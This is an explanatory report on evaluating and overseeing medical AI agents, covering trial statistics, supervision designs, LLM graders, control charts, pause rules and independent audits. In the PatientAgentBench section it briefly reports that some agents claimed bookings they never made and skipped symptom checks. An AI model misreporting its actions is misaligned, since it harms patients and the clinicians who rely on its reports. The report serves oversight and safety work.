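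A clinic may only need to know that its agent isn't much worse than its staff. If both really make errors in 2% of conversations and the clinic would accept an error rate one percentage point higher from the agent, it needs about 3,100 conversations per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a larger gap. A finding of "no significant difference" in a smaller study doesn't show that the gap is within that limit.

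A large service can collect this many conversations quickly. Alan's GPs handled about 4,000 a month in 2024, so two groups of 3,800 would take about two months, or a little over three if only conversations within Mo's scope counted. But scoring all 7,600 would take a clinician more than 600 hours at five minutes each, and having a second clinician check every rating would double that.

### What patients' ratings measure

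Patients can say whether they felt heard and whether they understood the answer, but most of them asked because they didn't know the correct answer.

The telemedicine study shows that patients' trust in an answer can be a poor guide to its accuracy. Twenty patients with cancer, who had not written the messages, also rated the answers. They found 93% of the physicians' answers about medical decisions at least moderately trustworthy, but only 51% of GPT-4's. The oncologists rated 98% of the physicians' answers and 97% of GPT-4's as fully accurate. For patient education, the patients trusted both sources about equally, even though GPT-4 made more errors.

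The two panels also disagreed about empathy. The oncologists rated GPT-4 as more empathetic, but the patients preferred the physicians, especially on medical decisions, where the median scores were 4 out of 5 for physicians and 2 for GPT-4. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's long answers, which included comforting words and lifestyle tips, seemed caring to the oncologists but made it hard for patients to find the important information. This is another reason not to substitute professionals' ratings of empathy for patients' own.

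Mo's speed and the reception chatbot's politeness are real benefits, but they can raise satisfaction without improving the advice. The patient with the rash might give five stars to a fast, friendly agent that never asked about breathing.

### Google's study of visit preparation

In October 2026, Google researchers published *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues), which removed the difference in speed by comparing two chatbots. One was an agent that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment. It asks about the reason for the visit, explains what is likely to happen, suggests questions for the doctor and writes a summary. The control was a chatbot with minimal instructions. Both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and used the same screen in the Google Health app.

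The analysis covers 866 conversations that 802 adults in the United States had between November 2025 and May 2026. Participants answered a survey after 460 of the conversations. Three primary care doctors who didn't know the study's design reviewed 272 of the completed conversations, one doctor per conversation.

| Share with a positive rating | Visit preparation agent | Control chatbot |
|---|---|---|
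| Participants: felt prepared | 73.8% | 57.0% |
| Participants: knew what to ask | 81.4% | 67.1% |
| Participants: satisfied | 74.0% | 62.0% |
| Doctors: comprehensive in every step | 67.2% | 50.6% |
| Doctors: medically safe in every step | 93.7% | 96.4% |

All the differences except the one in safety were statistically significant. They show that better instructions can make the same model more useful, but not that either chatbot prepares patients as well as a nurse or a printed list of questions would. The study also provides little evidence about the appointments. In a follow-up survey, only 59 participants said they had seen a doctor, and about 70% in each group had used the topics they had prepared.

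The groups may also have differed despite the random assignment. The researchers excluded conversations with ineligible participants and those that were empty, unrelated to health or started in another part of the app. This left 46% of the conversations with the agent and 37% of those with the control chatbot. In the remaining conversations, people using the agent were more often preparing to see a specialist (35% compared with 23%).

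Tan and colleagues conclude that the agent was more useful without being less safe, but they have too few safety ratings to support the claim about safety. About 12 of the agent's 189 reviewed conversations and three of the control chatbot's 83 fell short on safety in at least one step. The team would have needed about 1,000 conversations per group to reliably detect a difference of this size. They also found that 2.6% of the agent's conversations, and none of the control chatbot's, were very useful but not fully reliable. By the rule for clean records, finding none in 83 conversations is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.5%.

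The study's most interesting result for other services is that participants' ratings did not correlate significantly with doctors' ratings of the same conversations. Tan and colleagues conclude that patient satisfaction "is not a proxy for clinical quality". This is good advice, but the result is weaker evidence for it than it sounds. The team tested whether any correlation was stronger than 0.30 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), so weaker relationships may exist. The doctors rated most conversations well for safety, which left few bad ones for participants to notice. Only one doctor rated each conversation, so differences in strictness between doctors could also have hidden some of the relationship.

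On average, the agent did better than the control chatbot with both participants and doctors. Satisfaction figures can therefore help to choose between two versions of a chatbot, even when they are useless for finding individual conversations that went wrong.

### How missing ratings can erase a difference

The Mo trial's satisfaction scores come from 17% of patients in the Mo group and 24% in the control group. To see how much the missing ratings matter, it helps to write each group's true average as a combination of two parts:

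average of all patients = (share who answered × their average) + (share who did not × their average)

Suppose the patients who didn't answer the survey were a little less satisfied and would have given an average of 4.0 out of 5 in both groups.

- Mo group: 0.17 × 4.58 + 0.83 × 4.0 = 4.10
- Control group: 0.24 × 4.42 + 0.76 × 4.0 = 4.10

The 0.16-point difference disappears even though the missing patients were equally satisfied in both groups. The control group had more respondents, so their high ratings raise its average more.

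The difference could also disappear if the missing patients were much more satisfied than this. If non-respondents in the control group would have averaged 4.42, the same as its respondents, Mo's non-respondents would only have to average 4.39 for the difference to disappear. That is 0.19 points below Mo's respondents, as if about one in five of them had chosen a score one point lower.

With some ratings missing, Mo's true advantage could just as easily be larger than the one measured. Patients who were delighted with a quick answer may have closed the app before seeing the survey. The ratings alone are not enough to tell whether the measured advantage is too high or too low.

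A larger difference and a higher response rate make a result much more robust to missing ratings. In Google's study, participants rated 53% of conversations with the agent and 56% of those with the control chatbot. Among those who answered, 74% were satisfied with the agent, 12 percentage points more than with the control chatbot. If the control chatbot's non-respondents were as satisfied as its respondents, satisfaction among the agent's non-respondents would have to be only 49% for the difference to disappear. This is possible, but it would require a large gap between agent users who answered and those who didn't.

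A high response rate doesn't remove other biases. About 90% of patients who used AMIE completed the survey after the chat, but the study had no comparison group. In the PreA trial, Tao and colleagues had ratings from all analysed participants. Missing ratings are therefore unlikely to explain the 0.58-point difference, but patients' expectations of the chatbot still could.

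## How an operator should monitor a live service

A live service has enough conversations to show how often an AI agent makes the rare, dangerous mistakes that small trials miss. But the operator has to look for these mistakes, because patients often don't notice or report bad advice. The operator also has to keep checking, because a safe agent may become less safe after a new model, a rewritten prompt or a new medical guideline.

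### What to count at each step

The operator first defines which conversations the agent may handle. It then makes sure that the agent detects emergencies and hands them to staff, reviews the other conversations, records what went wrong and responds to it. Each step has at least one useful measure, but every measure can miss something.

| Step | What to measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Define scope | Share of the agent's conversations that it should have left to staff | Risky topics that nobody thought to exclude |
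| Detect emergencies | Missed emergencies as a share of all emergencies | Patients who went to another hospital or never sought care |
| Escalate | Needless escalations, and time until a member of staff answers | Patients who gave up while waiting |
| Review conversations | Time to review, and override rate (share of conversations that a clinician corrects or takes over) | Errors that the clinician overlooked |
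| Record incidents | Complaints, repeat contacts and later emergency visits | Harm that nobody connects with the chat |
| Respond | Time from the first report to a fix, and share of affected patients whom staff contacted | The same fault in a different kind of conversation |

Missed emergencies are the most important of these and the hardest to count. Suppose 1,000 of a service's 100,000 conversations a year involve an emergency, and the agent escalates 3,000 conversations, including 950 of the emergencies. It misses 50 emergencies (5%), and 2,050 of its escalations (68%) are needless.

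The operator can easily count the needless escalations, because staff see every one. The 50 missed emergencies are scattered among the 97,000 conversations that the agent did not escalate. If clinicians read a random 1,000 of those conversations, there is about a 60% chance that they will find no missed emergencies.

Clinicians will find more missed emergencies by reviewing conversations where they are likely, such as those in which the patient mentioned breathing or chest pain, or wrote again within two days. They can also check which patients went to an emergency department in the week after the agent advised them to stay at home. The operator has to count these visits separately from those where the agent told the patient to go, which are successes. An insurer can find visits to any hospital in its claims, though often weeks later, while a clinic may know only about visits to its own facilities.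 These searches can't show how many emergencies they missed, so the operator also needs to review a random sample of conversations.

The override rate is easy to measure, but it falls both when the agent improves and when supervisors stop reading carefully, which is also a risk with AI-drafted replies. To tell the two apart, the operator can add test conversations with known errors to the review queue and count how many errors the supervisors catch. The software must keep these tests from reaching real patients.

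The operator should track the slowest 5% of review times as well as the average, because a few very long delays may not show in the average. It should also record how often patients had left the chat before a clinician first read the advice.

### Why complaints are not enough

Voluntary feedback can drop quickly after a pilot. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an AI assistant that staff, not patients, used at Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc in Brussels to find information in patients' records, summarise it and write notes. During a one-month pilot, 28 physicians could rate each answer, and they rated 47 of 815 (5.8%). The hospital then gave the assistant to all its physicians, nurses and students. In five months, 1,028 people used it in 14,910 conversations but left only 190 ratings, covering less than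 1% of the answers.

Griot and colleagues think the pilot's higher rate came from enthusiastic volunteers who knew researchers were watching. They doubt that ratings alone are enough to supervise a system in routine use. They suggest reading a systematic sample of conversations and using other models to detect unsafe answers.

The ratings were also hard to interpret. One physician gave a thumbs-up to an answer but commented that it had left out the details of an eye operation described in a letter. Omissions were the most common reason for negative ratings in the pilot. Patients would find omissions even harder to notice than physicians do.

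Complaints can fall even if the agent becomes no safer. Suppose 1,000 conversations a year contain a potentially harmful error, patients notice 20% of these errors, and 10% of those who notice complain. The operator receives 20 complaints a year. If patients get used to the service and only 5% of those who notice complain, the operator receives 10, although the agent makes as many errors as before. Staff should investigate every complaint, but the operator shouldn't use the total to estimate how often the agent makes errors.

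### Four ways to supervise an agent

In the first design, a person watches every chat. In the Boston study of AMIE, Brodeur and colleagues gave this job to someone other than the clinician who would later see the patient. This is the safest arrangement for a first test with patients because the watcher can step in within seconds.

If clinicians review messages within a time limit, such as the 15-minute deadline in Mo's trial, they can divide their attention between conversations, but bad advice can reach a patient before they review it.

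A third design removes that risk by holding back all personal medical advice until a physician approves it. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested this with a version of AMIE that took the patient's history but was not allowed to suggest a diagnosis or treatment. A second agent checked every reply and rewrote any that contained such advice. After the chat, the system wrote a medical note and a draft message to the patient. A primary care physician could edit both, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

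The researchers used 60 invented cases played by actors. For comparison, 20 early-career physicians and a group of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants interviewed the same actors under the same rules. Twenty physicians with more experience reviewed the notes without knowing who had done each interview.

The reviewing physicians accepted AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases, the same share as for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The share for the early-career physicians was 80%. AMIE asked about 64% of the warning signs that the case writers considered important, compared with 40% and 52% in the human groups. Reviewing took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

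The physicians' edits made AMIE's diagnoses better in about four of the 60 cases and worse in 13. Independent raters judged that the physicians had not edited the patient message appropriately in 43% of cases. AMIE's diagnoses were already good, so edits could more easily make them worse than better, and the physicians had no special training for the task. From reading the edits, the researchers concluded that the physicians did consistently correct invented facts. In interviews, seven of the physicians said they found the editing mentally demanding, partly because AMIE's notes were long.

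This study is good evidence that the arrangement can work in principle, but it can't show how safe the arrangement is with real patients. The human groups were also doing an unfamiliar job, since physicians normally discuss possible diagnoses as they go. A live service would need to let the agent skip approval in emergencies. If the patient with the rash reports a swelling throat, the agent must immediately tell them to call an ambulance. Some of the physicians asked for more ways to act themselves, such as phoning the patient or calling an ambulance.

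The fourth design is sampling afterwards, in which the agent works alone and clinicians later read some of the conversations. It is by far the cheapest, but it mainly protects future patients, because the patients in the sampled conversations have already received the agent's advice.

### What each design costs in staff time

None of the studies reports the minutes needed to compare these designs directly, so the example below uses assumed figures, which an operator should replace with its own. Each year, the service has 100,000 conversations and a full-time clinician works 1,600 hours.

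- A chat takes ten minutes, whether a doctor or the agent conducts it.
- A watcher follows one chat at a time and talks to the patient for three minutes afterwards.
- In timed review, a clinician spends 30 seconds on each of four messages and 2.5 minutes on a closing message. The latter is close to the 153 seconds that Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues measured for answering a message with the help of a draft.
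- Approval before advice takes six minutes, which applies the 40% saving from the AMIE simulation to a ten-minute consultation.
- In sampling, clinicians read 5% of conversations, at five minutes each.

| Design | Clinician minutes per conversation | Hours a year | Full-time clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors only, no agent | 10 | 16,667 | 10.4 |
| A watcher for every chat | 13 | 21,667 | 13.5 |
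| Timed message review | 4.5 | 7,500 | 4.7 |
| Approval before advice | 6 | 10,000 | 6.3 |
| Sampling 5% afterwards | 0.25 | 417 | 0.3 |

In every design with an agent, staff must also handle escalations. At 3,000 a year and ten minutes each, these add 500 hours of staff time a year.

Under these assumptions, watching every chat takes more staff time than having no agent. If one clinician could watch three chats at once, staff time would fall to 6.3 minutes per conversation, about the same as for approval, but the clinician would have less attention for each patient. Timed review appears to take less staff time than approval, but it requires somebody to be on duty whenever the agent is running. For a service open 14 hours a day, that means at least 5,110 staff hours a year, however few patients write. A doctor can give approval when they have time, but the patient has to wait until then.

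Although sampling saves a lot of money, it is safer to begin with a watcher, move to approval or timed review, and rely on sampling only for kinds of conversation in which clinicians have rarely had to intervene. Even then, the sample gives limited assurance. If clinicians read 5,000 of a service's 100,000 conversations in a year and found none dangerous, the true rate could still be as high as 0.06%, or 60 dangerous conversations a year.

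### How Hippocratic AI monitors its phone agents

Hippocratic AI is an American company whose voice agents phone patients and answer their calls on behalf of hospitals and insurers. The agents book appointments, prepare patients for procedures and check on people with chronic illnesses. *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026), which the company published in April 2026, describes in unusual detail how it monitors them, drawing on more than ten million patient calls. The authors work for the company, so the paper is best read as an operator's description of its own methods.

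The company collects signals from the conversation, including hesitation, signs of distress, interruptions, requests for clarification and switches between languages. It also checks whether the agent carried out promised actions. After the agent books an appointment, for example, another program can check for the booking in the scheduling system and correct any mismatch during the call. Operators of written chats can't analyse tone of voice, but they could easily copy the booking check.

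Automated graders score every call, and staff review transcripts, escalation records and incident reports to look for rare faults. In a random 2.5% of calls, the company also has people recheck every field of the forms that the agent fills in from what patients say. In two periods in late 2025, they corrected 0.12% and 0.17% of the fields, and 0.58% and 0.44% of the checked calls had at least one wrong field.

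The reviewers also traced these errors to their sources: speech recognition or the setup of other parts of the system in 60% of the affected calls, and the form-filling model in the other 40%. Improving that model alone would have left most of the affected calls unchanged.

Short answers were one such problem, because the software could confuse "no" with "now". The company added a second check that compares similar-sounding words with the rest of the conversation, and errors on one-word answers fell from 2.4% to 0.2%. A chat service has no speech recognition, but its operator can likewise look for the cause of an error before retraining the agent.

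The company also changed how its agents escalate calls, using specialised models to ask more targeted follow-up questions before involving staff. Between June and August 2025, the share of calls that needed a transfer to a person or a review within 24 hours fell from 3.4% to 0.77%. Immediate transfers fell from 1.22% to 0.26%.

Mukherjee and colleagues present this as a reduction in needless escalations and report an error rate of 0.07% for escalation decisions. They may be right, but if that rate is a share of all calls and the errors were missed escalations, the agents missed about one in twelve of the calls that needed a person. A change in the mix of calls could also have lowered the escalation rate. An operator that wants to show that fewer escalations are safe should report missed and needless escalations separately.

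The paper's satisfaction and coverage figures are company data on a voice service, so they are weak evidence about written chats. Patients gave the agents an average rating of 8.95. At WellSpan Health, a health system in Pennsylvania and Maryland, the share of primary care practices covered by the call centres rose from 50% to 100%. In one WellSpan project, the agent contacted 1,627 people who were preparing for a colonoscopy. About 31% completed a conversation, and 460 gave a rating, averaging 8.65 out of 10. The people who hung up early might have given lower ratings.

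### Letting software grade the conversations

Clinicians can't read every conversation in a large service, but another language model can. It receives the transcript and a list of criteria, such as whether the agent asked about warning signs, and gives a score for each criterion. Operators risk treating these scores as facts.

AI graders have known biases. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time about which of two chatbot answers was better, but graders tended to favour long answers and answers written by their own model. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a comparison of five graders with clinicians, in which even the best grader matched the human ratings on only some of eleven criteria. Combining several graders into a jury helped only a little. The paper recommends checking a grader against physicians separately for each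 criterion, since a grader that is good at spotting missing facts may be bad at judging safety.

*MedConsultBench* (2026) describes a suitable procedure. Two clinicians score a set of conversations with the same instructions as the grader, settle their differences, and then the researchers compare the grader's scores with the agreed ones. For yes-or-no questions they use Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement in this field according to *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026). It corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

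kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The correction is important because unsafe conversations are rare. Suppose clinicians read 1,000 conversations and judge 20 unsafe. A grader that approves everything agrees with them 98% of the time, but its kappa is 0. A second grader flags 60 conversations, including 15 of the unsafe ones. It agrees with the clinicians only 95% of the time, but its kappa is 0.36 and it catches three quarters of the unsafe conversations. The operator should therefore also measure the share of unsafe conversations the grader catches, which the overall agreement rate does not show.

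The second grader would flag 6,000 of 100,000 conversations a year. If clinicians read a sample of these and found a quarter unsafe, the operator would estimate 1,500 unsafe conversations. Clinicians would also need to read some of the 94,000 that the grader approved. In a random 2,000 of those, they would find about ten or eleven unsafe ones, which implies about 500 more in total. Without this second sample, the operator would underestimate the number of unsafe conversations by a quarter.

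The grader is software too, and a new version may be stricter or more lenient. An operator should use the same grader when comparing two versions of the agent, and check its grades against clinicians' grades again whenever it changes.

### Testing a new version before patients use it

Even a small change to a prompt can alter how an agent behaves in unrelated conversations. The easiest way to catch this is to keep a fixed set of test conversations with answers that clinicians have agreed on. The operator runs the old and new versions on this set, several times each because the replies vary, and has clinicians review every case where the new version did worse. The set should include emergencies that begin as routine requests, such as when a patient asks for more amoxicillin and mentions a rash in passing.

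An agent's advice can become outdated when medical guidelines change, even if its software stays the same. If a recommended dose changes, for example, the agent may give the old dose and still pass all the old tests. Somebody therefore has to track new guidelines and update both the agent and the expected answers in the tests.

At the Brussels hospital, staff test each new model on exam questions and internal tasks, then let a small group of experienced users try it before everyone else. They also record which version produced each answer so they can trace faults. The user trial is a better safeguard than the exam questions, since Bean and colleagues found that exam scores hardly predicted how well people did with a model's help.

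In a fixed conversation, the patient's next message is already written, so the test can't show what would happen if the new version of the agent asked a different question. Simulated patients can respond to whatever the agent asks. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a free test system from Amazon in which a language model plays patients who are, for example, anxious, confused or sceptical. The agent can look up records, book appointments and request prescriptions in an artificial clinic. Two other models grade the whole conversation, including whether the agent carried out the actions it reported.

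The team tested ten models on the same 1,200 cases. The share of conversations with adequate triage ranged from 32% to 88%. Nearly all the agents recognised obvious emergencies, but many handled a refill or pharmacy change without asking about symptoms, even when the patient's record gave reason for concern. Some weaker agents reported bookings they had never made.

Replacing a model with a larger one from the same family can make a service worse. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave adequate triage in 36% of cases, while the smaller Gemini 3 Flash did so in 60%. In a separate experiment, better instructions brought an agent close to a 99% pass rate on all six of the test's scales without any change to the model, so a rewritten prompt needs as much testing as a new model.

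The scores are less reliable as a measure of real safety. Eight clinicians checked the graders on 75 conversations, and their scores were within one point of the graders' on a five-point scale in 79% to 93% of cases, about as good as the agreement between clinicians. But the graders scored safety almost a full point lower on average, so a "pass" from a grader is not equivalent to one from a clinician. The two grading models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also took first and second place in the test. Vatanparvar and colleagues hid the models' names from the graders, but a grader may still give higher scores to answers in its own style.

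Simulated patients can behave too uniformly, as they did in Bean and colleagues' study, so they are better suited to comparing two versions of an agent than to predicting how many patients will be harmed. With 1,200 cases per version, an operator has about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in adequate triage from 88% to 84%. Detecting small changes in rarer errors requires a much larger test.

The last test before release is to run the new version alongside the old one. At first, the new version writes replies to real messages, but only reviewers see them. The operator then assigns it a small random share of patients and compares its overrides, escalations and repeat contacts with the old version's. With a few hundred patients, this will reveal only large differences, so monitoring has to continue after release. AMIE's change of model after 50 chats would have been a good occasion for such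 a comparison.

### Control charts

Some of the numbers an operator checks each week will always go up, so it needs a way to tell ordinary variation from a real change. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues that operators should use proper statistical tests for this. One of the simplest tools is the control chart, which factories have long used to detect faults in production.

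The operator first measures the normal rate p during a stable period. It then draws limits around that rate, where n is the number of conversations that clinicians review each week:

limits = p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

If clinicians review 500 conversations a week and normally override 4% of them, the limits are 1.4% and 6.6%, so 20 overrides in a week would be typical and 34 would be a warning. A rate below the lower limit also deserves attention, because the reviewers may have stopped looking closely.

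The chart is slow to detect moderate changes. If the true rate rose from 4% to 6%, the number of overrides would cross the upper limit in about one week in four, so the operator would take four weeks on average to detect the change. A second rule helps, such as investigating whenever the rate has been above normal for eight weeks in a row. Reviewing more conversations just after an update helps more, because it narrows the limits when a change is most likely.

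For rare events, it is better to count the conversations between one event and the next. If a service normally has one dangerous conversation in 1,000, there is about a 5% chance that the next one will come within 50 conversations of the last. Two gaps this short in a row would happen by chance only about once in 400 times, so an operator that sees them should investigate immediately.

Charting each task separately can also hide a fault that affects several tasks. If an agent starts to overlook allergies, it may make one extra error in prescription chats and one in history-taking, too few to stand out on either chart. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes grouping tasks by the capability they depend on and combining their warning signs, which would make such a fault easier to see.

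### When to pause the agent

The operator should decide in advance what will make it pause the agent, because it is tempting to explain away a bad week once patients and managers depend on the service. Reasonable rules would include these:

- If the agent misses an emergency and the patient comes to harm, it stops handling that type of complaint until clinicians have read similar conversations.
- If the override rate crosses the upper limit after an update, the operator returns to the previous version while it investigates.
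- If reviewers catch fewer than 80% of the planted errors, they get fewer conversations each and a clinician approves all medical advice before patients see it.
- If nobody can review messages within the deadline, the agent accepts no new conversations.

The 80% figure is only an example, and a service for very ill patients should set a higher one. After any serious error, staff should also search earlier conversations for the same mistake and call the affected patients, even if none has complained.

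An operator can pause the agent only if somebody can take over. In the staffing example, the service needs more than ten full-time clinicians without an agent, but less than one to handle sampling and escalations with an agent. An operator that has cut its staff to that level can't switch the agent off without leaving patients unanswered. It should keep an earlier version of the agent ready to run, arrange for extra clinicians to be available at short notice, and practise the handover.

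## How outsiders should audit a service

An operator that monitors its own AI agent decides what to count and what to publish, and it usually has a financial interest in good results. Most of the field evaluations described so far have a similar weakness, because the researchers had built the software or worked for the organisation that used it. In an audit, people who do not run the service examine it periodically. They can check the operator's figures and compare the agent's conversations with those of staff.

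### Independence and complete logs

The operator may have to pay for the audit, but the fee should not depend on the findings, and the operator should not be able to choose the conversations or block the report. Clinicians should not rate conversations they supervised, as Mo's doctors did.

Auditors should draw their sample from a list of every conversation that patients started, including those the patient abandoned, a clinician took over or the agent's filter sent to staff. These conversations are easy to leave out. For example, the doctors' overall ratings of Mo excluded the 42 patients who quit early.

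For each conversation, auditors need all the messages, including hidden ones, with timestamps. They also need the version of the model and its instructions, any patient records the agent looked up, and every change a clinician made. Some software may not keep all of this. Fan and colleagues found that studies of medical agents assess task performance more consistently than the traceability of evidence.

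Auditors can check that the list is complete by comparing it with a count the operator doesn't control, such as the model supplier's bills. The operator also has to keep the data long enough. The Houston study of parents in intensive care lost some ratings because its platform deleted data after 30 days.

### A random sample of 3,000

If one in 1,000 agent conversations contains a serious error, auditors need to review about 3,000 randomly chosen conversations to have a 95% chance of finding at least one such error (by the rule of three, 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000).

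The calculation assumes that raters recognise every serious error they read. If they recognise only 80%, the sample has to grow to about 3,750.

A sample of 3,000 conversations can reveal a rare error, but it gives only a rough idea of how often the error occurs. If an error occurs in one of every 1,000 conversations, the sample would contain three on average, and three errors are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20 to 290 per 100,000 conversations.

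### Extra samples of risky conversations

A random sample consists mostly of routine questions, so auditors should also draw extra conversations from groups where errors are more likely or more dangerous:

- urgent symptoms, such as chest pain or trouble breathing
- medicines, where a missing warning or a wrong dose can cause harm
- children, whose symptoms a parent usually describes
- patients with limited proficiency in the service's language, whom the Boston and Houston studies excluded
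- handovers to staff, where information can get lost or the patient may wait too long

Simply adding these extra conversations to the random sample would distort the overall error rate. Suppose 90,000 of the 100,000 conversations are routine and 10,000 are high-risk. The random sample of 3,000 contains 2,700 routine and 300 high-risk conversations, and the auditors add 1,200 more high-risk ones.

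| | Routine | High-risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the service | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Conversations the auditors read | 2,700 | 1,500 | 4,200 |
| Potentially harmful errors found | 27 | 90 | 117 |
| Error rate in the sample | 1% | 6% | 2.8% |
| Estimated errors in the service | 900 | 600 | 1,500 |

The raw rate of 2.8% is almost twice the corrected estimate because high-risk conversations make up more than a third of the sample but only a tenth of the service. To correct this, auditors weight each sampled conversation by the number of conversations it represents. A routine conversation represents 90,000 ÷ 2,700, or about 33 conversations, and a high-risk one represents 10,000 ÷ 1,500, or about 6.7. Multiplying the errors in each group by these weights gives an estimated 900 errors in routine conversations and 600 in high-risk ones, which together make up 1.5%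 of all conversations.

The extra sample mainly helps auditors measure the error rate in the high-risk group more precisely. If that rate is 6%, the margin of error is about 2.7 percentage points with only the 300 conversations from the random sample, and about 1.2 points with 1,500.

The groups overlap, since a parent with limited French may ask about a child's medicine. The simplest solution is to put every conversation with any of these features in one high-risk group, as in the example. If auditors want separate groups, they need either to use a rule that assigns each conversation to only one group or to calculate each conversation's chance of selection. The sorting software will also miss some risky conversations and leave them in the routine group, so auditors still have to read a large sample of that group.

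### Comparing the agent with staff

An agent's error rate of 1.5% may be better or worse than that of staff. To find out, auditors need similar conversations that staff handled without the agent. In many live services staff get the difficult cases, so their ordinary conversations are a poor comparison. The operator can solve this by sending staff a random 3% or so of the patients whose questions the filter has classed as suitable for the agent.

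The auditors should then mix the two sets and remove signs of authorship: names, colours, automatic notices about AI and message times, since a reply within two seconds shows that the agent wrote it. They should leave the medical content alone, including any advice to see a doctor, which was deleted from GPT-4's answers in the Chinese study of cancer consultations.

Even in a blind comparison, raters may recognise the agent by its style, so auditors should ask them to guess who wrote each conversation and report how often the guesses were right. If raters recognise most of the agent's conversations, the comparison is not really blind, though it is better than no comparison.

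Suppose raters find potentially harmful errors in 60 of 3,000 staff conversations, or 2%, and estimate that the agent's rate is half a percentage point lower. Allowing for chance, the agent's true rate could be from about 1.1 points below the staff rate to 0.1 points above it. The auditors could conclude that the agent is not much worse than staff, but not yet that it is better.

If clinicians supervise the agent, raters should score each conversation twice, once for what the agent wrote by itself and once for the advice the patient had received by the end, including any correction. The difference between the two error rates shows how much supervision reduces errors, which the operator needs to know before cutting back on it.

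### What counts as a potentially harmful error

Raters need a written definition of "unsafe", because the word can mean anything from a fatal dose to an incomplete answer. Two chatbot studies from autumn 2026 offer a good starting point. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots*, tested five public chatbots on 30 questions about recurrent mouth ulcers. They counted an answer as potentially unsafe if a statement or a clinically important omission could plausibly cause material harm, whether through delayed care, an unsuitable medicine, false reassurance, needless alarm or unnecessary treatment. A minor gap counted only if it could plausibly change what the person did, delay care or cause other material harm.

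For the patient with the rash, an auditor would count a failure to ask about breathing, but not a failure to mention that cool clothing may relieve the itching.

By this standard, Wang and colleagues found 16 of 150 answers (10.7%) potentially unsafe or misleading. *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar share, 30 of 252 (11.9%), for questions about kidney disease caused by diabetes. The most common faults were incomplete information about medicines and advice on drinking fluids that was not tailored enough to the individual patient. That study tested chatbots including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the problem also affects newer models than those in most field evaluations.

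These rates are higher than the 1.5% to 3.6% of oncologists' answers that reviewers judged potentially harmful in the Chinese cancer study, but the figures aren't directly comparable. The researchers who tested the chatbots chose questions to cover risky topics, let each chatbot answer only once, and used a broad definition. No doctors answered the same questions. An audit avoids this problem by applying one definition to both the agent and staff.

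Because the definition is broad, raters should also record how severe the harm could be. Otherwise, an agent that sends 50 patients to hospital needlessly will look the same as one that tells 50 patients with emergencies to stay at home. Raters should not know what happened to the patient, since a bad outcome can make reasonable advice look careless.

### Two raters and a third for disputes

Before the audit, raters should practise on conversations that will not count towards the results and discuss their differences. Both chatbot studies did this. Yu and colleagues used 30 practice answers and reviewed every one where raters disagreed about safety.

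The studies settled disagreements between raters differently. In the study by Wang and colleagues, five dental clinicians, who could see which chatbot had written each answer, rated the answers separately and then discussed disputed ones until they all agreed. Yu and colleagues hid the chatbots' names and let the majority of five raters decide, without discussion. Hiding the names is clearly better. Discussion can correct an oversight, but a senior doctor may also persuade the others, so auditors should lock the independent ratings before any discussion and publish them.

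Two raters can read each conversation, with a third deciding disputes without knowing who gave which rating. Using five raters would be too expensive for thousands of conversations. At five minutes per reading, two raters would need 1,200 hours for the 4,200 agent conversations and 3,000 staff conversations. If they disagreed about 5% of them, the third rater would need another 30 hours. The total is roughly three quarters of a full-time clinician's year, which a large service can afford. Small clinics can't, but several that use the same agent could share an audit if each also checks its local information, such as opening hours and emergency numbers.

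Auditors should report Cohen's kappa for the two raters as well as their percent agreement. Suppose one rater found 90 of the 117 errors in the example, the other found 78, and both found the same 51. The raters agree on 98.4% of the 4,200 conversations, but their kappa is only 0.60.

The overlap also gives an estimate of how many errors both raters missed. The second rater found 51 of the first rater's 90 errors, or 57%. If the second rater found the same share of all errors, their 78 errors would be 57% of a total of about 138. The two raters found 117 different errors between them, so both would have missed about 21. The real number is probably higher, because some errors are obvious to both raters and others are hard for anyone to find. The third rater should therefore also read a random sample of the conversations that both raters approved.

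Yu and colleagues report a multi-rater kappa of 0.854 for agreement among five raters on safety. Auditors should expect less agreement on real chats. The raters had a reference list of essential facts and serious omissions for each of the 42 questions, but patients raise problems that no list covers. High agreement also doesn't prove that the raters are right, because they may all miss the same errors.

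### Following up patients

Raters can judge only what is in the conversation, so where privacy law allows, auditors should also link conversations to patients' later emergency visits, hospital admissions and deaths. They can do this for all 100,000 conversations, since matching records takes far less time than reading conversations.

Auditors can use the records to find errors that the samples missed. If the agent told a patient to stay at home and the patient was in intensive care two days later, a clinician should read that conversation. Auditors must keep such cases separate from the random sample, because they were chosen for their bad outcomes.

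Auditors can also compare patients who used the agent with the 3,000 whom the operator randomly sent to staff. This comparison doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the advice, but it isn't very sensitive. If 1% of the staff's patients visited an emergency department within a week, auditors could reliably detect an increase only if the agent's rate was about 1.5% or higher.

### What the operator should publish

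An audit is of little use to patients and other clinics if the operator publishes only a favourable percentage. A useful report would include:

- the exact model, instructions and software version, with the dates on which each was in use
- the patients and topics that the service excluded, and how many conversations the filter turned away
- the denominator of every percentage, such as all patients who received an offer or only those who accepted it
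- how often clinicians corrected the agent or took over, and how quickly they read its messages
- every safety incident, with the operator's response
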